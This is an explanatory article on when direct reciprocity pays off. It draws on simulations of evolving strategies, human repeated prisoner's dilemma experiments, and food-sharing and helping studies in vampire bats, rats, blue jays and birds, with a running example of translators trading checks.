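Tkadlec and colleagues could simulate only small populations because every player played every other. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak had each player choose one partner per generation, so each played two games on average, and simulated populations of up to 100,000. Populations of 1,000 to 10,000 stayed highly cooperative at cost-to-benefit ratios of up to 0.997, but cooperation collapsed at 0.998. If a check takes 4 hours, a ratio of 0.997 leaves each translator a surplus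 of about 43 seconds a round.

Population size mattered more as the surplus shrank. When the cost was about 95 per cent of the benefit, players with two rounds of memory got 54 per cent of the maximum payoff in populations of 100, 97 per cent in populations of 1,000 and 99 per cent in populations of 10,000. In one series with one-round memory and a cost of 99 per cent of the benefit, cooperation failed completely below about 2,500 players, then rose with population size, reaching about 91 per cent at 100,000. This is because a cooperative community's advantage over refusers shrinks towards zero in proportion to the surplus, while the gain from exploiting a helper stays about as large as the cost of a favour.

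Nowak measured how long populations stayed cooperative or uncooperative when the cost was 95 per cent of the benefit. Uncooperative spells lasted around 100,000 generations with very rare mutation, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent. Mutation shortened these spells in both small and large populations, but its effect on cooperative spells depended on population size. In a population of 100, more mutation only shortened them. In a population of 1,000, a moderate rate extended them to about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as with very rare mutation. According to Nowak, this is because a large population can hold a variety of reciprocating strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional help.

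For reciprocity to spread, players must also sometimes copy players who earned less. If they almost always copy whoever earned more, it is very hard for reciprocity to take hold in a population of refusers, because the first few reciprocators earn less than the refusers around them.

### How new strategies arise

The results also depend on which strategies mutation produces. In Nowak's simulations, each of a new strategy's probabilities of helping had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0, a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, and otherwise could fall anywhere between. This favours extreme strategies such as tit-for-tat, which would seldom arise if every value were equally likely. When every value was equally likely, many of the games never reached high payoffs. Tkadlec and colleagues found cooperation without this bias, but in smaller populations and with much longer simulations.

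A bias in which new strategies arise can also reduce cooperation. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared mutants drawn at random from all strategies with mutants that changed individual responses of an existing one, and found less cooperation with the second kind. The minimum benefit-to-cost ratio in such a simulation therefore depends partly on how new strategies arise.

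In the simulations by Tkadlec, Nowak and their colleagues, reciprocity is also easy to learn. Players can copy another's whole strategy, including how it would respond to situations neither player has seen, and remembering the past carries no penalty. The figures are long-run averages over many generations, so they can't be used to predict what a particular office would do within a few years.

### Short partnerships and mistakes

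Nowak's main simulations use endless games. The results were essentially the same when a partnership had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending after each round, but stability then requires a v/s ratio of only 1.001. The ratio must therefore still exceed 1/w, even with frequent mutation and a large population. Frequent mutation and a large population make it more likely that a cooperative strategy will be found and kept when one exists. At w = 0.5, two reciprocating translators still do worse than a refuser who exploits one of them.

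Players in these simulations also made very few mistakes. Some of the games Nowak studied lost efficiency when the minimum error rate rose to around 1 per cent.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, examined errors and the chance of another round more systematically, but assumed rare mutation and weak selection. They counted cooperation as successful if players helped more than half the time. For an endless game without errors in a large, randomly mixing population, their formula gives a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 for deterministic strategies that react only to the partner's last move, and about 2.2 for those that react to both players' last moves.

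Longer partnerships lowered the required ratio for almost every class of strategy. The exception was deterministic strategies that react only to the partner, which did best at a w of about 0.9. Longer memories lowered the ratio further, but only in partnerships long enough to use them.

At any error rate above zero, no benefit was large enough for those same deterministic strategies to promote cooperation. In an endless game without errors, tit-for-tat players who begin by helping keep helping each other, while those who begin by refusing keep refusing. The difference between these two groups is the only part of the calculation that favours cooperation more as the benefit grows. Errors eventually make the first move irrelevant, so this difference disappears. Deterministic strategies that use both players' last moves could still promote cooperation at low error rates, but not at high ones.

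In a long partnership, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant against always defect at a ratio only slightly above 1, far below the minimum of 5. Under weak selection, all strategies remain about equally common, including the reverse of tit-for-tat, which helps refusers and refuses helpers. Reciprocators must then do well among many players who reward refusal. Selection in Nowak's simulations was strong enough to make such strategies rare, which helps explain why cooperation survived there with a much smaller surplus.

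## Do people cooperate once the threshold is passed?

Simulated players follow programmed rules, so experimenters test how people respond to the same incentives by paying volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters choose the payoffs and the chance of another round, so they can set a game just above or below a threshold and count how often people cooperate.

### Creating an uncertain end

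A laboratory session has to end, and players who know which round is the last have a reason to refuse to help in that round. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the usual solution. After each round, a random draw determines whether the same two players continue to another. The experimenter announces the probability of continuing, w, beforehand.

In early work, w seemed to matter little. When Roth and Murnighan raised it from 0.105 to 0.895, the share of players who cooperated in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But each person played just one partnership at each value of w. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 later papers in which people could learn from a series of partnerships. They estimated that the same change in w would raise first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent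 in a person's first partnership, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

Most players seem to understand the random draw. In Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, players guessed on average that a partnership would last 1.96 rounds when w was one half and 3.81 when it was three quarters, close to the correct values of 2 and 4. Dal Bó also ran games of the same expected length with a known last round, and people cooperated significantly less in those, as backward induction implies.

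An uncertain end and a discount on future payoffs are interchangeable in the formulas, but people respond to them slightly differently. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of making interactions indefinite in the laboratory. Even at the same discount rate, people defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected the interaction to last longer.

### Six versions of one game

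Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested the thresholds on 266 undergraduates at New York University. A player earned 50 points for refusing a partner who cooperated, 25 when both refused and 12 for cooperating with a partner who refused. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, and w was one half or three quarters. Each student played only one of the six resulting versions, with a series of anonymous partners whom the computer picked at random. A session lasted about 50 minutes, enough for 23 to 77 partnerships.

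In these games, what a player gains by refusing depends on what the partner does, so they are not donation games. But (T − P)/(T − R) replaces the benefit-to-cost ratio in the equilibrium threshold, and it equals 1.4, 2.5 and 12.5 for the three rewards.

| Reward | w | Smallest w for equilibrium | Smallest w for risk dominance | Share of cooperators needed | Cooperated at the start of the first partnership | Cooperated at the start of all partnerships |
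|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none high enough | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

The "share of cooperators needed" is the lowest probability of the partner reciprocating, rather than always refusing, at which a person expects to gain by cooperating. It is the invasion barrier from the previous section, applied to one person's beliefs. Cooperation is risk-dominant when this share is below one half.

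The students' first choices had little to do with the thresholds, but their choices followed the thresholds more closely with practice. In the version where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in partnerships that began in the first ten rounds of the session to 6 per cent in those that began in rounds 111 to 120. In the two versions that passed only the equilibrium threshold, it fell from 31 to 22 per cent. In the three that also passed the risk-dominance threshold, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent.

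Passing even the higher threshold did not guarantee cooperation. With a reward of 48 and w at one half, cooperation was risk-dominant by a clear margin, yet students began only 39 per cent of their partnerships by cooperating. More practice would probably not have raised this rate. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to the students' choices and used it to simulate much longer sessions. Simulated cooperation stayed at around 40 per cent in this version, but came close to 100 per cent with the same reward and w at three quarters.

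Distance above the equilibrium threshold also predicts cooperation poorly. The version with a reward of 48 and w at one half is 0.42 above it, but students cooperated much more in the version with a reward of 40 and w at three quarters, which is only 0.35 above. The share of cooperators needed ranks the two correctly, since it is 38 per cent in the first version and 27 per cent in the second.

Students were more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they would probably now be playing with somebody else. In the version with a reward of 40 and w at three quarters, this raised the chance by 34 percentage points. They were also generally more likely to cooperate after a long partnership than after a short one. Chance differences in a few early encounters could therefore lead two groups with identical incentives to cooperate at different rates.

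### Doubt about the partner

The 2016 survey covers 32 combinations of payoffs and w, with 2,415 people making 157,170 choices. By the seventh partnership, 14 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49 per cent when it could. When the games are sorted by whether cooperation was risk dominant, the figures are 16 per cent for games where it was not and 56 per cent for games where it was. In games that passed the equilibrium threshold but not the risk-dominance threshold, people cooperated about as rarely as they do when they meet only once.

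Above the risk-dominance threshold, a ten-point drop in the share of cooperators needed went with a rise of roughly ten points in the chance of cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation is high only when it is very robust to doubt about what the partner will do. They could not tell whether this share predicts cooperation better than the distance of w above the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures move almost together in the existing experiments. Almost three quarters of the people in the survey took part in studies co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

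The survey includes an equation that predicts first-round cooperation from the payoffs and w. For the translators' payoffs, the version fitted to fifteenth partnerships predicts cooperation rates of 34 per cent at w = 0.6, 47 per cent at 0.75 and 60 per cent at 0.9. All three values of w are above the equilibrium threshold of 0.57. These figures are rough because the predicted rate rises smoothly with w and the equation does not account for thresholds.

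Doubt matters partly because of the sucker's payoff, which is what a player gets when a partner cheats. The equilibrium threshold does not include this payoff. Blonski and Spagnolo pointed out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that standard models of collusion and informal contracts ignore it. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter threshold that includes it in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that this threshold had strong predictive power in an experiment.

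Two of their games show how much the sucker's payoff can matter. In both, w was 0.75, well above the equilibrium thresholds of 0.33 and 0.50. But a player who cooperated with a refuser lost 3.5 or 8 times as much as each side gained from mutual cooperation, which raised the risk-dominance thresholds to 0.80 and 0.90. By the seventh partnership, no more than 5 per cent of players in either game opened by cooperating. In other experiments at the same w, with broadly similar gains from refusing but much smaller losses, between 40 and 59 per cent did. Each game had only 20 players, but a few unusual people can't explain a difference this large.

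### What strategies do people use?

A person who cooperates at the start may be following any of several strategies. Researchers usually estimate which mixture of candidate strategies best fits everyone's moves, allowing for occasional mistakes. In the later partnerships of their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that tit-for-tat and always defect together accounted for about 80 per cent of the data. In their survey, these two strategies and grim trigger together make up the majority in 15 of the 17 sets of estimates, and hardly anyone used win-stay, lose-shift.

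In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) proposed a different pattern called "Semi-Grim", in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, refuse after mutual refusal and choose at random if only one cooperated. Such disputes are hard to settle with data without errors, because if both players cooperate in every round, nobody learns how either would have responded to a refusal.

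### Benefit-to-cost ratios with errors

Fudenberg and colleagues created these missing situations by having the computer reverse each move with a probability of 1/8. Their game was also a true donation game, so it tests the benefit-to-cost ratio directly. Helping cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, for ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4. The chance of another round was 7/8. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's refusal was accidental or deliberate.

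Without errors, a ratio of 1.14 would be enough for tit-for-tat at this w. Errors raise the minimum to 1.52, according to the formula in the section on mistakes, so the lowest ratio in the experiment is slightly too low. Always defect was the only equilibrium at that lowest ratio. The table shows the results for the last four partnerships of each session.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Chose to help in the first round | Chose to help in all rounds | Estimated share of uncooperative strategies | Estimated share that did not retaliate for a first refusal |
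|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54% | 32% | 43% | 18% |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 17% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 61% | 19% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 23% | 63% |

Help increased most between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over always defect only at ratios of 2.5 and 4, so if cooperation had followed risk dominance, the largest increase would have been between 2 and 2.5. Risk dominance therefore predicted cooperation less well here than in games without errors. Raising the ratio from 2.5 to 4 doubled the surplus from mutual help but did not significantly change how much people helped.

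The totals understate how much the strategies changed. At a ratio of 1.5, the most common strategies were always defect (29 per cent of players) and tit-for-tat (19 per cent). At a ratio of 2, 28 per cent of players used a form of grim trigger that stops helping for good only after three consecutive rounds containing a refusal. At a ratio of 4, 20 per cent used tit-for-two-tats. The estimates show no significant evidence that anyone exploited that strategy by refusing every other time. No one appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift either, although it was an equilibrium at that ratio.

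Fudenberg and colleagues also tried lower error rates at a ratio of 4. Players chose to help 59 per cent of the time when the computer reversed one move in eight, 82 per cent at one in sixteen, and 78 per cent with no errors. Strategies that overlook a first refusal made up 82 per cent of the total at one in sixteen and 40 per cent without errors. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first refusal was an accident.

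Where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, but between 14 and 23 per cent of players always refused to cooperate. Most people played only about eleven partnerships, which may have been too few to learn what worked best. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Fudenberg and colleagues. It is less certain which strategies the players used. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the original data with an additional strategy, "Payback", which resembles tit-for-tat but can be an equilibrium. Most of the support for tit-for-tat shifted to Payback.

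### Playing against a known strategy

If people hold back only because they doubt their partners, removing that doubt should make them cooperate whenever doing so is in their interest. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt by having people play against a computer program that they knew used grim trigger. Before every choice, the screen showed them the program's next move. With the experiment's payoffs, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if w was above 0.5 and to refuse in every round if it was below.

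Each person played 24 partnerships at six values of w. Among 100 students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at w = 0.1 to 76 per cent at w = 0.7. Using the estimates in the survey, Duffy and colleagues calculated that it would have risen only from 16 to 63 per cent with human partners, even after 25 partnerships. Removing doubt about the partner therefore seems to have made the students respond more strongly to w.

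The 100 participants still did not follow the threshold closely. At w = 0.4, more than half cooperated in the first round, although refusing would have earned them more. At w = 0.7, about a quarter refused when they should have cooperated. Only 2 of the 100 made the best choice in every round of every partnership. Only one of 149 online workers did so, as did 3 per cent of another group of students, who faced values of w up to 0.85.

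Two kinds of mistake were common. About half the students cooperated at least once after their own refusal had made the program stop cooperating for good, which could only lose them points. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then refused, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. This makes no sense when w is constant, because players face the same choice in every round. Players did this more often as they gained experience.

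These mistakes make experiments between people harder to interpret. A player who suddenly refuses to help a cooperative partner may appear to be acting out of distrust or by accident, but may instead be guessing that the partnership is about to end. Some of the shortfall in cooperation above the threshold would probably persist even if everyone knew exactly what their partners would do.

### From the laboratory to everyday favours

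Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, conclude that theoretical models are good at describing when people cooperate but less good at predicting which strategies they use when the end of the interaction is uncertain. They also caution that laboratory results are hard to extend to real life, where reciprocity is more difficult to measure. Players in an experiment can read the exact value of every outcome from a table, while a translator deciding whether to check a colleague's work has to guess how long it will take, how useful it will be and whether the colleague will still be around next year.

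The translator knows the colleague, whereas players in the experiments by Dal Bó and Fréchette and by Fudenberg and colleagues were anonymous and could not choose their partners or talk to them. Conversation alone may change which threshold matters. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derived a separate threshold for players who can talk before choosing their strategies. When this threshold and the two usual ones gave different predictions, people's behaviour was consistent with the new one.

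The stakes are also small. In the 2011 experiment, a student gained between 1 and 11 cents by refusing a cooperative partner, and in the experiment with errors, a favour cost about 7 cents. People might be generous with a few cents and less so with four hours of work. Fudenberg and colleagues checked for such generosity by asking their players to divide some money with a stranger at the end of the session. They concluded that concern for others was not a key factor in who cooperated when selfish incentives strongly favoured cooperation. Generosity could still matter more near the threshold, where those incentives are weak.

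None of these experiments made people pay to receive help. In theory, only the net value of help should affect their behaviour, but the payment itself may also matter. Rossetti and Hilbe note that human players are sensitive to negative framing, even though theoretical predictions usually depend only on the relative sizes of the payoffs. A player who received 10 points for every favour and had to hand back 3 might value the partnership less than one who received 7.

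An experiment could also vary which party does the work. At w = 0.9, the survey's equation predicts that moving the translators' three hours of reading from the receiver to the helper would reduce first-round cooperation from 60 to 31 per cent.

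## Do animals trade help when the benefit exceeds the cost?

Experimenters can tell students the benefit and cost of a favour, but with animals they have to measure both. In the theory, both are counted in reproductive success, the number of surviving offspring an animal leaves over its life, and a single favour changes that number by far too little to detect. Biologists therefore measure something that should affect it, such as food, weight, effort or time until starvation. Stevens and Duque point out that animals also rely on stand-ins for reproductive success, since they make their decisions about food, mates and danger.

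A study that measured food only in grams would find a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1 for every gift of food. The true ratio can be much higher because food has diminishing returns, so a gram is worth more to a starving animal than to a full one. Researchers don't need a common scale for the two partners, though, since they only have to compare a rat's effort in helping with the food that the same rat gets back.

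### Blood measured in hours

Common vampire bats live entirely on blood and starve after about three days without it. About 7 per cent of 340 adults and 33 per cent of 258 younger bats failed to feed on a given night, according to *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015). Those that do feed take a very large meal. Back at the roost, a hungry bat may lick the mouth of a fed one, which then regurgitates some blood.

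Gerald Wilkinson studied this behaviour in Costa Rica between 1978 and 1983 and published the results in *Nature* in 1984. He compared costs and benefits in terms of time until starvation. A fasting bat's weight follows an exponential decay curve, falling quickly after a meal and then more and more slowly. A well-fed donor is on the steep part of the curve, so it loses less time by giving blood than the recipient, on the flatter part, gains.

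Suppose, using made-up figures, that a bat's reserves halve every 24 hours after a full meal and that it starves at 72 hours, when an eighth is left. A donor that gives away 5 per cent of its reserves just after feeding would starve 1.8 hours sooner.

| Hours since the recipient last fed | Hours the recipient gains | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 48 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 8.6 | 4.9 |

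On any exponential curve of this kind, the recipient gains more time than the donor loses, as long as the donor still has more left than the recipient started with. But the ratio of time gained to time lost also depends on the donor's condition. If the donor last fed 24 hours ago, it loses 3.6 hours by giving the same amount, and the ratio for a recipient that has gone 48 hours without food drops from 3.6 to 1.7.

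Hours of survival are an imperfect measure of reproductive success. A few extra hours save the recipient only if they keep it alive until its next meal, and a just-fed donor needs the hours it gave up only if it then fails to feed on two nights in a row. With a nightly failure rate of 7 per cent, the chance of that is about 1 in 200.

Wilkinson estimated in a 1990 article, as reported by the website Gender Inclusive Biology, that around 25 per cent of the bats die each year and that about 80 per cent would die without food sharing. The higher figure is based on the chance of failing to feed two nights in a row. Calculating it from the adult failure rate gives 81 per cent if each night is independent of the last, but the nights may not be independent, since an injured bat is likely to go hungry several nights running. The estimate also covers all food sharing, including what mothers give their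 young, so it is weak evidence of the value of one gift between unrelated adults.

### Who feeds whom

Most of the sharing Wilkinson saw in the wild was within families. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reviews those data. Of 110 donations, 70 per cent were from mothers to their pups. Among 21 other donations for which Wilkinson knew the bats' histories, 16 were between close relatives and only one was between unrelated bats. In all 21 cases, the two bats had roosted together more than 60 per cent of the time.

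Wilkinson used this association between roost-mates to measure w, the chance of another round. He told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Wilkinson 1984*, that he got the idea from Axelrod and Hamilton's paper, which he read after he had begun counting bats at their roosts. He also kept nine bats from two populations in captivity and starved one at a time for a night. Twelve of the 13 food donations came from members of the hungry bat's own population. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received food from an unrelated bat it had fed earlier, and it was fed on four of them. That is more than chance would predict, but the sample is very small.

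In a later, larger experiment, *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) fasted 20 captive bats in turn over two years and recorded 204 donations. The bats had all lived together for years, so differences in familiarity could not explain who fed whom. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 per cent were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than recipients did, which counts against the idea that hungry bats just pester others until they give in.

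About four partners fed each hungry bat, and the size of a donation was only weakly related to what the donor had last received from that partner. Giving between two bats was more clearly balanced over the whole two years. The bats seemed to weigh a long record of past dealings, as Sen's agents do, and were not playing tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move.

Captivity may also have made the bats more generous. Wilkinson told Sridhar that Carter's bats seemed to compete to feed a hungry companion, whereas the hungry wild bats he had studied had to beg. He thinks this is because captive bats always get enough to eat, while wild ones usually have little to spare. In the model's terms, captivity lowers the sending cost s. Sharing among unrelated captive bats is therefore weak evidence that the benefit would be large enough in the wild, where Wilkinson saw little sharing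 of this kind.

### From grooming to food

Vampire bats that are strangers do not start by giving each other blood. Carter and Wilkinson put together five females caught at sites 20 to 90 kilometres apart in Trinidad. In three sets of fasting trials over about five weeks, none fed another, although they groomed each other more over time and began to beg for food.

For *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) caught 19 adult females at one site in Panama and 8 at another, introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, and later merged all the bats into one colony. They ran 638 fasting trials over 15 months. Among the wild-caught adults, grooming developed in 78 per cent of the possible new pairs, but food sharing developed in only 16 per cent.

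Grooming usually came before food sharing. In pairs that went on to share food, the future recipient groomed the future donor more and more often until the first donation. In pairs that never shared, grooming stayed low. Once one bat had fed another, the recipient was also more likely to feed the donor in return. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with fewer than five expected by chance.

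Carter and colleagues see this as evidence for "raising the stakes", a strategy of starting with small favours and increasing them if the partner responds. Starting small makes the first favour less risky, because a bat that grooms an unresponsive stranger loses a little time but no food.

The availability of other partners also affected how soon bats shared food. Among pairs of strangers that came to share, those isolated in small cages took an average of 18 days, while those in the large colony took 232. This is consistent with bats having less to gain from a new partner when they already have familiar ones. Physical closeness alone cannot easily explain the link between grooming and food sharing, because the link was stronger in the small cages, where every bat was close to every other.

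The first meeting seems to matter much less than the months that follow. A 2024 follow-up, *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted*, scored the first six hours of contact in 35 of the introduced pairs and found that these hours did not strongly predict later cooperation.

None of this shows that a bat feeds a partner because the partner feeds it. The direct test would be to stop a bat from repaying its partner and see whether the partner then feeds it less. Carter and Wilkinson called for such a test in 2013, and Carter and colleagues were still calling for one in 2020.

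### Rats that pull for each other

Rats are easier to experiment on because they can learn to give food on demand. A rat pulls a stick to slide a tray towards the cage, which brings an oat flake to a partner behind a wire mesh but nothing to the puller. *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor* (Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky, 2012) reports an experiment with 14 female rats. Each rat first spent seven minutes beside a partner that either pulled for her, usually about four times, or did not pull at all. The two then changed roles, and she had seven minutes in which she could pull for that partner.

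The effort of helping depended on the tray's resistance, which ranged from 1 newton, an easy pull, to 5 newtons, about the most a rat could manage. A symbol in front of the cage indicated how hard the tray would be to pull, and the rats had learned what each symbol meant.

The rats pulled more often for partners that had helped them, and less often for either kind of partner as the resistance rose. Tiredness could explain some of that decline, but not how long the rats waited before their first pull. They waited longer when the symbol showed a heavier tray, but only with an unhelpful partner.

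The simplest version of the theory predicts that a rat will help fully up to some level of pulling resistance and not at all beyond it. A gradual decline in help does not rule out such a threshold, because each rat may have a different one. Rats can also help a little, whereas players in the donation game must help fully or not at all. But rats that pulled at all for a partner that had just refused to help them were more generous than tit-for-tat.

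The rats pulled sooner and more often when the food was for themselves. Testing whether a rat will pull for its own food lets researchers compare benefit and cost without measuring reproductive success. If a rat will pull a 3-newton tray for its own oat flake, the flake is worth more to it than the effort. Repeating the test at each resistance, with hungry and well-fed rats, could show roughly where b falls below s, but not how far b exceeds s when it is larger.

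In a second experiment, the tray was always easy to pull, and the partner was either well fed or had gone short of food overnight. After receiving help, the rats pulled more for light partners than for heavy ones when the partners were hungry, but more for heavy partners when they were well fed. Schneeberger and colleagues suggest that rats help those who need food most, but may otherwise favour heavy partners because these tend to be dominant and could punish them.

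The help in this second experiment had come from a third rat, so it tested generalised reciprocity, which Rutte and Taborsky (2007) had already found with similar equipment in *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*. The threshold w ≥ s/v, however, assumes that the same partner repays the favour. Carter describes a later experiment by Rutte and Taborsky in which help from an unknown rat raised pulling by 20 per cent, and help from the same partner raised it by a further 51 per cent.

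Rats may judge a partner's need by smell. *The smell of hunger* found that rats adjust their help to odours that seem to show whether a partner has eaten, and argues that these cues are probably hard to fake. According to *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*, they also respond to the quality of the help they have received. Rats also groom each other reciprocally without training, which *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* cites in response to critics who object that these experiments rely on training and artificial equipment.

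### Why waiting is hard for blue jays

In the rat experiments, a favour and its return were only minutes apart. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) tested whether impatience stops blue jays from cooperating. The jays played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food against an opponent that either reciprocated or did not. In some treatments the birds could eat after each round, and in others the food built up over several rounds before they could reach it. Cooperation stayed high when the opponent reciprocated and the food accumulated, but declined in every other combination.

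Accumulation helps because it removes the choice between food now and more food later. Suppose a translator cares only about the next payment, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. If each round is paid immediately, refusing brings 7 hours and helping brings 3. If three rounds are paid together, refusing throughout still brings 7, because the partner stops helping after the first round, while helping throughout brings 9. Even this translator would then prefer steady help to steady refusal. A translator who knew which round was last in each batch would do better still by refusing only in that round, for a total of 13 hours.

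Stevens and Duque report that animals typically wait only seconds or minutes for a larger portion in tests with food rewards. If bats discounted favours at that rate, a meal returned next month would be worth almost nothing to them, and the delay formula would rule out sharing at any realistic benefit.

Researchers dispute whether the comparison is fair. Carter objects that the jays had to learn an artificial task with no natural or social cues. Some birds store food in thousands of places and find it again months later, although they too might do badly in a laboratory test of patience. Natural selection can favour a habit that benefits an animal over its lifetime, even if the animal doesn't value or foresee the later reward. In that case, the discount factor that determines whether the habit spreads depends mainly on how likely both partners are to survive and meet again, and may have little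 to do with the impatience seen at a feeding tray.

### How common is reciprocity in animals?

Sceptics of reciprocity in animals, such as Stevens and Hauser (2004), argued that it requires an animal to judge quantities and time, resist temptation, and remember and punish cheats, which few species may be able to do. In an experiment that Stevens and Duque describe, even people became much worse at remembering what a partner had last done when they dealt with other partners in between. Simulations suggested that tit-for-tat would have trouble evolving with so many errors.

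Carter replies that these requirements apply to tit-for-tat or deliberate calculation, not to reciprocity as Trivers first described it. Trivers's version included dropping a poor partner for a better one. An animal can do that without keeping a tally, based on a general liking for those who have treated it well.

Experimenters gave one low-ranking female in a group of wild vervet monkeys the ability to open a food container for the group. The others immediately groomed her more relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female gained the same ability, the first one's advantage fell by about half. Carter counts this as reciprocity through partner choice. The monkeys responded to the size of a benefit, so the experiment bears more directly on the benefit b than most tests of tit-for-tat do.

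Clutton-Brock raised another objection in 2009, arguing that no supposed case of reciprocity had shown a cost, in the sense that helping reduces the helper's reproductive success in the short term. Carter and Wilkinson agree that nobody has shown this, but doubt that anyone could, because a habit that evolved by raising lifetime success cannot also lower it. The cost would be easier to show if it were defined as in the donation game, as the helper's loss when no help is returned. Researchers could measure that loss by comparing helpers whose partners can repay them with helpers whose partners cannot, though it would be hard to follow both groups for long enough to count their offspring.

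Reciprocity isn't needed to explain help that has no net cost to the helper. The pied flycatchers that joined their neighbours in attacking an owl may have been protecting themselves. In a later experiment by Krama and colleagues, described by Carter, flycatchers nesting 20 to 24 metres apart always joined in, even for neighbours that had not helped them. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped them. A nearby owl threatens the helper's own nest, so the helper gains on balance from attacking it, as in the snowdrift game. When the owl is farther away, the neighbour gets most of the benefit, and help becomes conditional, as the theory predicts.

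The flycatchers also seemed to take into account why their neighbours had not helped. They later helped in 20 of 21 cases when the experimenters had removed the neighbours, but in only 2 of 20 when recorded calls had made it seem that the neighbours were at home.

*Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, nevertheless calls the question unsettled and notes that researchers increasingly favour other explanations. Birds that join an attack late face less danger than those that start it, and a larger group is more likely to drive the owl away. These points suggest that the cost of joining is smaller than it first appears, but they do not explain why flycatchers would treat absent neighbours so differently from unwilling ones.

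### Has anyone tested the inequality itself?

No study has measured b, s and w together well enough to test whether help stops when w falls below s/b. The rat experiments varied effort and need but not the chance of meeting again. The flycatcher experiments changed benefit and cost together by moving the nests, without measuring either. Wilkinson estimated quantities close to all three in vampire bats, but in different units and without varying any of them. None of these studies subtracts the cost of receiving help, although a hungry bat may spend several minutes licking donors' mouths.

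The figures for vampire bats allow a rough calculation of the threshold. Suppose each of two adults fails to feed on 7 per cent of nights, and they share a roost on 60 per cent of nights. On about 4 per cent of nights, each then needs help that the other could give. If yearly mortality is 25 per cent, the chance that both survive from one night to the next is about 0.998. Under the rule for help that is rarely needed, the net value of a donation must be only 1.04 times its cost. Even if other bats met nine in ten of these needs, a net value of 1.38 times the cost would be enough.

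The curve of weight loss suggests that a well-fed donor could easily meet either figure, so more precise measurements of b and s might not change the answer much. The calculation depends far more on the assumption that a bat which refuses to share permanently loses its partner's help, and nobody has yet shown that such a bat loses any help at all.
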